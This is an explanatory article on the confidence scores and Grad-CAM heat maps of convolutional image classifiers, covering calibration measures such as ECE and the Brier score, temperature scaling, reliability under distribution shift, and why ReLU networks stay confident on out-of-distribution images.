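# Confidence and Uncertainty in Explaining Convolutional Image Classifiers, and When to Trust Them

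## What do a classifier's confidence score and its explanation each tell us?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a widely used type of classifier that applies small learned filters across the image, layer after layer, and turns the results into a score for each label. CNNs are used for tasks ranging from grain inspection to medical diagnosis. Along with its label, a CNN normally gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, which users tend to read as the probability that the label is right. Separate software can add an explanation, most often a heat map showing how much each part of the image contributed to the network's output.

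Other decisions can depend on the confidence score. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) argue that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its detection network has low confidence about an obstacle, and that a diagnosis network should pass low-confidence cases to a doctor. A heat map instead shows which parts of the image supported a label, so a person can check whether those parts make sense.

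### From pixels to a confidence score

A bird classifier might have three possible labels: sparrow, finch and wren. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights, often three pixels wide and three high. The network places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The results form a feature map, a grid with high numbers wherever a patch matched the filter's pattern, such as a dark edge on a light background.

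These patterns come from training, in which the software runs through many labelled images and adjusts the weights in small steps so that the correct label gets a higher probability. Each later layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the layer before it, so edges can combine into more complex patterns, such as the barring on a wing.

After the last convolutional layer, the network combines its feature maps into one raw score for each label, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. Suppose the photograph produces logits of 4 for sparrow, 2 for finch and 1 for wren. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

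$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of label $k$. The three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and they add up to 64.7. Dividing each by that sum gives about 0.84 for sparrow, 0.11 for finch and 0.04 for wren. The classifier returns "sparrow", and its confidence is the largest of the three probabilities, 0.84.

Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 14, 12 and 11 would give the same 0.84. Its probabilities always add up to one over the listed labels, so even a photograph of a bicycle would be classified as a sparrow, a finch or a wren. The formula also does not guarantee that 84 per cent of answers with this score are right. Agreement between confidence and the actual share of right answers is called calibration, and researchers have to measure it on images with known labels.

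### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a heat-map method that works on many kinds of CNN without retraining them. The method uses the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to fairly complex patterns and the feature maps still record where in the image each pattern occurred.

The calculation starts from one label, say sparrow, and its logit $y^c$. For every number in every feature map $A^k$, the software computes a gradient: how much the sparrow logit would change if that number rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all $Z$ positions in the map, which gives one weight per feature map:

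$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

A large positive weight means that more of this pattern would raise the sparrow logit. The software multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In a toy example with two feature maps of four cells each, the first map holds 0, 1, 2 and 5 and has a weight of 2, while the second holds 3, 1, 0 and 0 and has a weight of −1. The weighted sum is −3, 1, 4 and 10, and ReLU turns it into 0, 1, 4 and 10. The last cell contributed most to "sparrow". The first cell counted against the label, so ReLU set it to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative cells because, they reason, these probably belong to other categories in the picture.

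Real maps are only a little larger. For the VGG and AlexNet networks used in the Grad-CAM paper, the grid is 14 by 14, and software enlarges it to the size of the photograph and colours it in. The result is coarse: in one of the paper's examples, the map clearly highlights a cat but doesn't show why the network predicted "tiger cat" in particular. The paper therefore also combines Grad-CAM with a finer pixel-level method that shows the stripes.

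The method can also produce a map for any label on the list. Given a photograph of a cat and a dog, it can produce a separate map for each animal. It would also produce a map for "finch" from the bird classifier, even though that classifier gave finch a probability of only 0.11.

### Why the heat map does not show confidence

Grad-CAM breaks down a single logit, while confidence depends on the gaps between several. In CNNs that compute each logit as a weighted sum of the averages of their last feature maps, the heat map's cells before ReLU add up exactly to the label's logit. If the finch logit in the example were 3.9 instead of 2, the confidence in "sparrow" would fall from 0.84 to about 0.51, and "finch" would be almost as likely. But if the increase came from a feature map with zero weight for sparrow, the sparrow heat map would not change.

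The usual way of drawing the maps removes still more information. A screen needs values in a fixed range, so software commonly applies min-max normalisation to each map separately:

$$F' = \frac{F - \min F}{\max F - \min F}$$

Min-max scaling turns the toy map 0, 1, 4, 10 into 0, 0.1, 0.4, 1. A map ten times weaker, with cells of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, gives the same result, so both appear on screen with one cell in the brightest colour. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) describes min-max as the most frequent choice in work that locates objects with networks trained only on whole-image labels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defends a fixed range as necessary for comparing maps across many images. This is reasonable for comparing their layout, but scaling each map separately removes differences in strength. The book also warns that a single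 outlying value can distort the display until everything seems about equally important.

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, ran into this problem with CNNs that detect two defects in barley kernels, a pink fungal infection and missing skin. When they drew the maps separately, the strongest cell of every map got the same shade, even though the underlying values could differ drastically. They instead used one scale for a whole set of maps, set by the 99th percentile of the values rather than the maximum so that a few extreme cells would not wash out the rest. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which draws maps for human-named concepts, reports a related fault. Scaling each image by its own minimum and maximum substantially raised the activation on negative images (examples without the concept), so a viewer would see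 highlights in images that had little to highlight.

*Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu, 2026) examines a classifier that assigns mineral grains in microscope images of rocks to 25 categories. The classifier is a vision transformer rather than a CNN, but its heat maps are rescaled in the same way. The paper shows heat maps for two correctly labelled grains, one predicted with a probability of 0.967 and the other with 0.806. The second prediction left almost six times as much probability for other labels (0.194 against 0.033). Readers cannot recover that difference from the colours, and the caption warns that intensities cannot be compared between panels because each was min-max scaled separately.

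The example shows how a display can omit a number that the classifier had already produced. We can't conclude from it that the grain at 0.806 was the riskier case, because both answers were right, the grains were picked for illustration in the original analysis, and Wood and colleagues did not evaluate calibration.

Putting two heat maps on a common scale lets readers compare their strength, but strength still doesn't measure confidence, because the calculation leaves out the logits of the other classes. The simplest fix is to print the confidence score next to the map. The map itself may also be unstable, since heat maps can change with the method and its settings.

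### Two sources of uncertainty

A low confidence score can have different causes. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a hypothetical bird classifier that receives two pictures. One shows a bird too blurred for anyone to identify the species, and the other shows an apple.

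The blurred bird is an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the image or its label. The photograph lacks the detail that separates a sparrow from a finch, and more training images would not supply it, though a sharper photograph would help. Aleatoric uncertainty also includes ambiguity, as when two experts give the same clear picture different labels.

The apple illustrates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. The picture may be perfectly sharp. The trouble is that the training images contained no apples, and here more data could help: developers could add pictures of other objects and a label for "not a bird". An apple is an extreme case. A sparrow species missing from the training set, or a familiar one photographed from an unusual angle, raises the same kind of uncertainty in a milder form. (The NIST report does not itself use the two terms.)

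Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are not always easy to separate. A network trained only on sharp photographs may do badly on slightly blurred ones. If it improves after training on blurred photographs, some of the uncertainty that looked aleatoric was epistemic.

A single softmax score does not separate the two. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 could come from the blurred bird or the apple, and the apple might also get 0.95 for "wren". The right response to the blurred bird is to get a better photograph, but the apple should go to a person or a different model. Some researchers have therefore tried to map which parts of an image cause the uncertainty.

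### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers hope that scores and heat maps will help people decide when to trust a classifier and when to rely on it, two things that are easy to confuse. Trust is the belief that the classifier will do its job well, while reliance is acting on its answer. A grain inspector with a long queue may accept every label from a machine she distrusts. A radiologist may trust a system and still read every scan herself because hospital rules require it.

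Appropriate reliance means following the classifier when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. How often a user follows the classifier is a poor guide to whether their reliance is appropriate. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right. A user who accepts every answer makes 10 errors. A user who overrules 10 answers at random will, on average, catch one error and reject nine correct answers. To do better than either, a user needs information that differs between right and wrong answers. A confidence score is useful to the extent that it provides this information.

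Studies of explanations do not always measure whether users can tell which individual answers to reject. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that once a system performs about as well as people do, the purpose of explaining it is to establish appropriate trust. In their experiments, Grad-CAM visualisations helped untrained users pick out the stronger of two networks, even when both made identical predictions. This is useful to someone choosing between two products, but it is a judgement about a whole network rather than about its individual answers.

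### Two proposals to make confidence part of the explanation

The NIST report treats a system's limits as part of what it owes its users. It sets out four principles for explainable AI:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output. This is separate from whether the output is right.
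- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output.

Under the knowledge-limits principle, the bird classifier should not name a species for either picture. For the apple, it could report that it found no bird, which Phillips and colleagues count as both an answer and an explanation. For the blurred photograph, it could report that it found a bird but the image quality was too poor to identify the species. This message is more useful than a score of 0.4 alone because the user can try a clearer photograph.

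The principle describes the behaviour but not how to achieve it. The report mentions an internal confidence threshold for the blurred bird but gives neither its value nor a procedure for checking the scores compared against it. A threshold of 0.8 won't catch mistakes that the network scores at 0.95. The apple is even harder to handle because softmax over bird species cannot return "no bird", so designers must add a separate check.

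*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) proposes a system that gives both a decision and an explanation, with a confidence level for each. The system also has a "warning light" that comes on when an input falls outside the range of the training data. Elton argues that this light is needed because neural networks succeed by interpolating between a very large number of training examples rather than extracting general rules, so their answers deserve little trust when an image is far from all of those examples.

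The paper's worked example is the diagnosis of lung nodules, small growths visible on a scan. Two earlier research groups built networks with one output for whether a nodule is cancerous and others for visual attributes that clinicians rated from 1 to 5, such as how spiky the nodule's outline is. Both groups presented the attribute scores as an explanation of the diagnosis. Elton objects that neither group showed that the attributes played any part in the diagnosis. The outputs share their early layers and then split into branches, so a network could in principle score the outline correctly while basing the diagnosis on something else.

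Elton therefore proposes to measure how strongly each branch depends on the layer where they split, using mutual information:

$$MI(X,Y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} p(x,y)\,\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This quantity is zero when two variables are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. Unlike Pearson correlation, it also detects nonlinear relationships. With a separate confidence level for the explanation, a doctor might see a high-confidence diagnosis with a low-confidence explanation, and would know to treat the explanation with caution.

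*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) is sceptical of the whole approach. Developers train self-explanations on human annotations of good explanations, so training rewards explanations that convince people, whether or not they match the model's reasoning. The paper finds no known way to make self-explanations faithful and says that even measuring faithfulness is very hard. Much of the paper is about language models, but the criticism also applies to the lung networks, whose attribute scores are learned from clinicians' ratings. Mutual information answers it only partly, because two outputs can depend on the same layer when both track nodule size, without either being the reason for the other.

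The warning light does not have this weakness because it relies on comparing the new image with the training images, and that comparison can be sound even if the explanation is wrong.

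## When a classifier says it is 90 per cent sure, how often is it right?

A confidence threshold, such as the one the NIST report suggests for the blurred bird, works as intended only if the scores are accurate. Suppose a classifier labels a hundred photographs, each with a confidence of 0.9. If 90 of the labels are right, the scores are accurate. If 70 are right, the classifier is overconfident, and if 97 are right, it is underconfident. In published tests, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranges from less than one percentage point to about 80. The gap depends on the network, its training and, above all, how closely the new images resemble the training images.

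### Measuring the gap

Guo and colleagues write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label, $Y$ for the true label and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

In words, a fraction $p$ of the images that receive confidence $p$ are labelled correctly. Nobody can check this exactly, because confidence is continuous and a test set may contain only one image with a score of 0.8438. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins, such as all scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

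A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The points of a perfectly calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many images each bin holds, so a reader can't tell from it whether a wide gap is based on three images or three thousand.

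The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the gap in each bin, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the images:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of images in bin $m$, and $n$ is the number in the whole test set. For a test set of 1,000 images in three bins, the calculation could look like this:

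| Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.08. More than half of it comes from the 300 images in the middle bin. For uses where the worst case matters most, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error as the largest gap in any bin, here 0.15.

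### The faults of ECE, and the Brier score

The measured error depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose 100 images have a confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.52, while another 100 have a confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.78. In separate bins, each group has a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. In one bin running from 0.6 to 0.7, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.65, so the measured error is zero.

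Narrower bins reduce this problem but leave fewer images in each. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gives ten images a confidence of 0.5 will often get four or six right, and sometimes three or seven. On average, chance alone produces a gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.12 in a bin of ten such images, and about 0.01 in a bin of 1,000.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed that these two biases can change which network appears better calibrated. Wide bins push the estimate down and small samples push it up, but small samples have less effect on more accurate networks, whose results vary less within a bin. Within one family of CNNs, the more accurate versions appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. ECE values are best compared within a paper, because papers choose bins differently.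 Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, whereas Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images.

Averaging can also hide differences between groups. If "sparrow" predictions with a score of 0.8 are right 95 per cent of the time and "wren" predictions with the same score are right 65 per cent of the time, equal numbers of each give an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of zero. ECE in its usual form checks only the chosen label's score, so if the classifier gives "sparrow" 0.84 and "finch" 0.11, ECE does not test the 0.11.

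The Brier score needs no bins and uses every probability:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

The Brier score for image $i$ is the sum of $(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$ over all labels $k$, where $p_{ik}$ is the probability the classifier gives label $k$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for all others. The score ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). If the bird classifier gives sparrow 0.84, finch 0.11 and another label 0.04, it scores about 0.04 when the bird is a sparrow and about 1.50 when it is a finch. A classifier gets its best expected score by giving the true probabilities. For an event that happens 80 per cent of the time, the best probability to give is therefore 0.8.

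However, the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. A network that gets more labels right can improve its score even if its calibration gets worse. Minderer and colleagues found the Brier score so closely tied to classification error that they had to subtract the part predicted by error to see differences in calibration. Reporting both measures along with accuracy is sensible.

### Why accurate networks became overconfident

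In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that this no longer held. They compared LeNet, a five-layer CNN from 1998, with ResNet-110, a 110-layer CNN, on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.049. ResNet-110 was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy, and its ECE was 0.165.

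Part of the explanation is that training reduces a loss, which for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true label. If a sparrow image's true label gets a probability of 0.84, the loss is 0.17. The network already labels the image correctly, but training can still lower the loss to 0.01 by raising the probability to 0.99. One way to raise it is to scale up the logits. Doubling the logits of 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example to 8, 4 and 2 raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98 without changing the predicted label.

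A large network can classify nearly all of its training images correctly, and after that, training reduces the loss mainly by raising the network's confidence. The network also becomes more confident on new images, where some of its confident answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer ResNet trained with stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. After a planned cut in the size of the training steps, the loss on test images fell and then began to rise. Over the same period, the share of wrong labels fell from 29 to 27 per cent, so the network's probabilities were getting worse even as its choice of labels improved.

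Guo and colleagues also varied the design of the networks one feature at a time. ECE grew with the number of layers and the number of filters per layer. It also grew when they added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, although accuracy improved slightly. Strengthening the penalty on large weights reduced ECE, even beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. They do not claim to have shown causes.

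### Temperature scaling

If the logits are too far apart, the obvious remedy is to bring them closer together. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the bird classifier's logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76, so the confidence in "sparrow" falls from 0.84 to 0.63. The order of the labels stays the same, so the prediction and the accuracy do too. A $T$ below 1 raises confidence, which suits an underconfident network.

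To find $T$, developers set aside labelled images that the network did not train on and choose the value that gives the lowest average loss on them. The network's weights do not change, and the search takes a fraction of a second. These are some of the results that Guo and colleagues report for CNNs:

| Network | Test images | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
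| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-50 | 200 bird species | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-50 | 196 kinds of car | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-152, stochastic depth | House numbers | 0.004 | 0.002 |

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every other, has about 10,000 parameters to fit for CIFAR-100, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 images to fit them on. It raised ResNet-110's ECE to 0.255. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor, but the fitted factors were almost identical, so the method was nearly equivalent to using a single temperature. Most of the calibration error in these networks was apparently in the overall level of confidence, which one number can correct.

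All these tests drew the fitting images and the test images from the same source.

### Newer networks err in different ways

By 2021, the link between accuracy and overconfidence looked weaker. Minderer and colleagues evaluated 180 models from 16 families and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others, were among the best, as was MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions. They still appeared better calibrated than older networks after temperature scaling.

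The amount of training data did not explain the difference. One CNN had an ECE between 0.018 and 0.019 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. Minderer and colleagues speculate that the architecture matters, particularly whether it uses convolutions.

They also asked which of two networks a developer should choose if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. Their scenario sets separate penalties for a wrong answer and for handing a doubtful image to someone else. For two versions of the same CNN, the more accurate one had the lower penalty as long as it handed over no more than 70 per cent of the images. However, its lead in accuracy was large (0.08, compared with a difference of 0.009 in ECE), and the consequences of real errors are seldom so simple.

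Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three networks that they class as current (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) and three older ones on ImageNet. The current networks were more accurate but systematically underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design ideas from transformers, labelled 86.2 per cent of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094. An older vision transformer reached 81.8 per cent with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reversed the order, lowering the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the transformer. A high ECE may therefore be a minor problem if it comes from a uniform bias and the developers have suitable images for correcting it.

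Researchers do not yet know why these networks are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, preliminary training on huge image collections and techniques that restrain the network during training as possible causes, but do not separate their effects. One such technique, label smoothing, takes a small share of the training target of 1 for the true label and spreads it evenly over all labels, including the true one. With three labels and 10 per cent smoothing, the target for "sparrow" is about 0.93, and a network that reached 0.99 would be penalised.

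Results on ImageNet did not carry over to medical pictures. Hekler and colleagues adapted two CNNs (ResNet and ConvNeXt) and two transformers to breast ultrasound, photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays of children. The CNNs were better calibrated on all four sets, and they were also more accurate. Hekler and colleagues suggest that CNNs are well suited to the local textures and edges in such images, which is plausible but untested. The breast set has only 780 images, which would put an average of 52 in each of the 15 bins even if none had been used for training, so chance could account for a good part of the ECE there. The retinal set, with more than 109,000 images, does not have this problem.

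Knowing whether a network is overconfident or underconfident on ImageNet is little help in choosing a medical classifier. Testing it on a few hundred labelled images from the intended clinic would be more informative than relying on its reputation, provided that later images resemble the test images.

### When the new images differ from the old ones

New images often differ from those a classifier was trained on, for example when a hospital buys another scanner or a camera trap moves to another forest. Such a distribution shift usually lowers accuracy, and confidence may not fall with it. In 2019, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues published the first large comparison of methods under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. Minderer and colleagues summarise it as finding that both accuracy and calibration got worse under shift, and that methods that improved calibration on familiar images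 did not necessarily do so on shifted ones.

Hekler and colleagues examined this with ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet pictures that software has damaged in 19 ways, such as blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, the older networks became more overconfident, but ECE fell in the current networks. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset the current networks' initial underconfidence.

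Because of this cancellation, recalibration can also do harm. An underconfident network might have an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.88 on familiar images. The fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would raise the average confidence to about 0.88. On damaged images, the original confidence and the accuracy might both fall to 0.65. The original scores would need no correction there, but the fitted temperature would raise them and make the network overconfident. For EVA, temperature scaling increased ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. ConvNeXt benefited from recalibration on a freshly collected version of ImageNet but not on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet had misclassified them.

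The current networks also lost their resilience on medical images. When Hekler and colleagues adapted them to skin lesions and then damaged the images, ECE rose along with the error rate in every architecture. They conclude that the networks were resilient on ImageNet because of preliminary training on vast numbers of similar pictures. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the damaged skin images, and they recommend it, with temperature scaling, where calibration matters. However, their results on severe shift are a reason to check the scaling before relying on it.

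Artificial damage to images only approximates the changes a classifier encounters in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models, both CNNs and transformers, on eight tasks with real shifts. The images included mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples with different staining, chest X-rays from different patient populations and wildlife photographs from new locations.

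The most effective correction for a single network came from Roschewitz and colleagues, who added pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the images used for fitting the temperature. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well across most datasets. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, and plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted images. None of the available labels is right for a texture, so including textures presumably lowers the network's confidence, which helps where accuracy has dropped. On several datasets, however, it made calibration on familiar images worse.

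They also found that starting from a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad collection of images) gave better calibration than training from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Using an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, also improved calibration on both kinds of image. They recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging, and leaving out the textures, which often worsened the calibration of ensembles. Special training losses gave no consistent benefit when networks were recalibrated afterwards. Without recalibration, the best results came from combining label smoothing with a penalty on overly certain predictions, which halved the ECE under shift on two of the datasets.

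### Two studies from 2026

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 networks, several of them CNNs, on satellite and aerial photographs. They kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a final layer for each task. On clean images, networks pretrained on satellite data had an average ECE of 0.034, and general-purpose ones 0.038. They then added artificial clouds to the images. At the middle level of severity, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34. At the highest level it was 0.15, and individual networks' ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Clouds at that level cover the whole picture, so low accuracy is expected, but confidence should have been low too.

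The networks' calibration ranking on clean images barely predicted their ranking under cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. By contrast, Minderer and colleagues had found that the architectures with the best calibration on ImageNet also tended to be the best calibrated on shifted versions of it. The studies differ in their images, networks and amount of retraining, and 16 networks are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. Still, a developer cannot assume that a network that is well calibrated on clean images will remain so when the images change.

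Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, barely changed the average ECE of the satellite networks under medium cloud, moving it from 0.400 to 0.403. A final layer based on a Gaussian process, which considers a range of possible functions instead of one, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Ensembles of five helped a little. Their members shared the same fixed network and differed only in the last layer, which may be why they helped less than the ensembles of Roschewitz and colleagues.

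Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, report more encouraging numbers for temperature scaling. They tested CNNs trained in the standard way on six shifted datasets, and scaling lowered the ECE on five. The ECE fell from 0.122 to 0.062 on tissue images from another hospital and from 0.419 to 0.057 on satellite images from other regions, but it rose from 0.258 to 0.362 on damaged pictures from Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on the damaged pictures was only 0.24, and underconfidence cannot add more than the accuracy to the ECE, so scaling almost certainly raised the confidence of a network that was already too confident on them.

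These mixed results make sense if the effect depends on whether the network was overconfident or underconfident on the fitting images. If it was overconfident, the fitted temperature is above 1 and lowers confidence on every image, which usually helps under shift. If it was already well calibrated, the temperature is close to 1 and little changes, as with the satellite networks. If it was underconfident, the temperature is below 1 and raises confidence, which adds to the overconfidence that shift brings. A developer can tell which case applies from the fitted value of $T$ before the classifier goes into use.

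Zhang and colleagues' own method works during training. They assume that networks lean too heavily on fine detail, such as grain and noise, which changes easily from one source of images to another. So they remove fine detail from some of the training images, in much the same way as JPEG compression does. Because this tends to make the network underconfident on ordinary images, they compute two gradients at each step. One, $g_{\text{main}}$, improves the classification of the mixed images, and the other, $g_{\text{cal}}$, improves calibration on the unfiltered ones. When the two point in conflicting directions, the software removes the conflicting part from the main gradient:

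$$g = g_{\text{main}} - \frac{g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\lVert g_{\text{cal}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{cal}}$$

For a small enough step, the update then does not worsen calibration on ordinary training images. On damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, the method had an ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.235 for standard training, and slightly higher accuracy. On the tissue images, its ECE was 0.024, compared with 0.026 for Mixup, an older and simpler technique that trains on blends of two images. Mixup did a little better than the new method on Tiny-ImageNet.

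The paper also sets Grad-CAM heat maps next to the confidence results. In its wildlife examples, networks with standard training give wrong answers with high confidence, and their maps highlight the background, while the new method's maps highlight the animal. These are a handful of chosen pictures, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the position of the highlights predicts calibration across a test set, so the examples do not establish that a map centred on the animal is a sign of trustworthy confidence.

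### One image at a time

Calibration describes a group of predictions, but a user usually has only one image. As Lehmann and colleagues point out, a classifier can be calibrated without being informative. Suppose 80 per cent of the photographs from a garden feeder show sparrows and the rest show finches. A classifier that answers "sparrow, 0.8" whatever the picture has an ECE of zero. Its Brier score is 0.32, against 0 for a classifier that always gives the right answer a probability of 1. Its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it cannot help a user pick out the finches.

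A network that does use the pictures can have a milder form of the same fault. Suppose it gives 1,000 photographs from the feeder a confidence of 0.9. 900 are sharp, and 95 per cent of their labels are right. The other 100 are blurred, and only 45 per cent of their labels are right. In total, 900 labels are right, which matches the score. But if a user can see that her photograph is blurred, its label is more likely to be wrong than right. After a week of rain, half of the photographs with this score may be blurred. Even with the same network and the same accuracy on each kind of photograph, only 70 per cent of its answers at 0.9 would then be right. Accuracy at the same score can also differ between groups of patients.

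## Can a network tell when an image lies outside what it has learned?

The blurred photographs from the feeder show birds that the classifier was trained to recognize, but the apple in the NIST example belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Confidence should be low for an image from outside the training distribution, called an out-of-distribution image, but it often isn't, and it can be as high as for a familiar image. Researchers have developed several ways to catch such images. Some need only the logits, while others require training the network several times. Most work much better on images that look nothing like the training set than on images that resemble it.

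### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the problem is built into most CNNs. These networks apply ReLU after most of their layers. The proof runs as follows:

1. A convolution only multiplies and adds, and ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. As long as no number inside the network crosses zero, each logit is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant.
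2. The points where some number crosses zero divide the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the network is linear.
3. Multiplying all the pixel values of an image by a growing factor moves the input along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it. Because there are finitely many, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
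4. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. The label with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others, and the gap keeps growing.

Suppose there are two labels, whose logits rise by 0.3 and 0.1 for each unit of distance, and ignore the constants. At distance $d$ the gap is $0.2d$, and the confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2d}}$$

This gives a confidence of about 0.88 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 50, although the input at 50 has even less in common with the training images. The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two labels have exactly the same rates in the final region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Temperature scaling does not help, because with $T = 2$ the confidence still reaches 0.99995, at distance 100 instead of 50. Radial basis function networks, an older design whose scores fade with distance from the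 training examples, instead give all labels nearly equal probability far from the data.

Real images cannot lie arbitrarily far from the training data, because each pixel value has a minimum (black) and a maximum (full brightness). As Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images, and only experiments can show how serious the problem is. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 0.95 on new CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed random noise. They also multiplied the pixel values of noise images until the network was 99.9 per cent confident, which typically took a factor of about 8, and then brought the values back into the permitted range. The network's confidence was still above 0.95 for 99.9 per cent of the resulting images.

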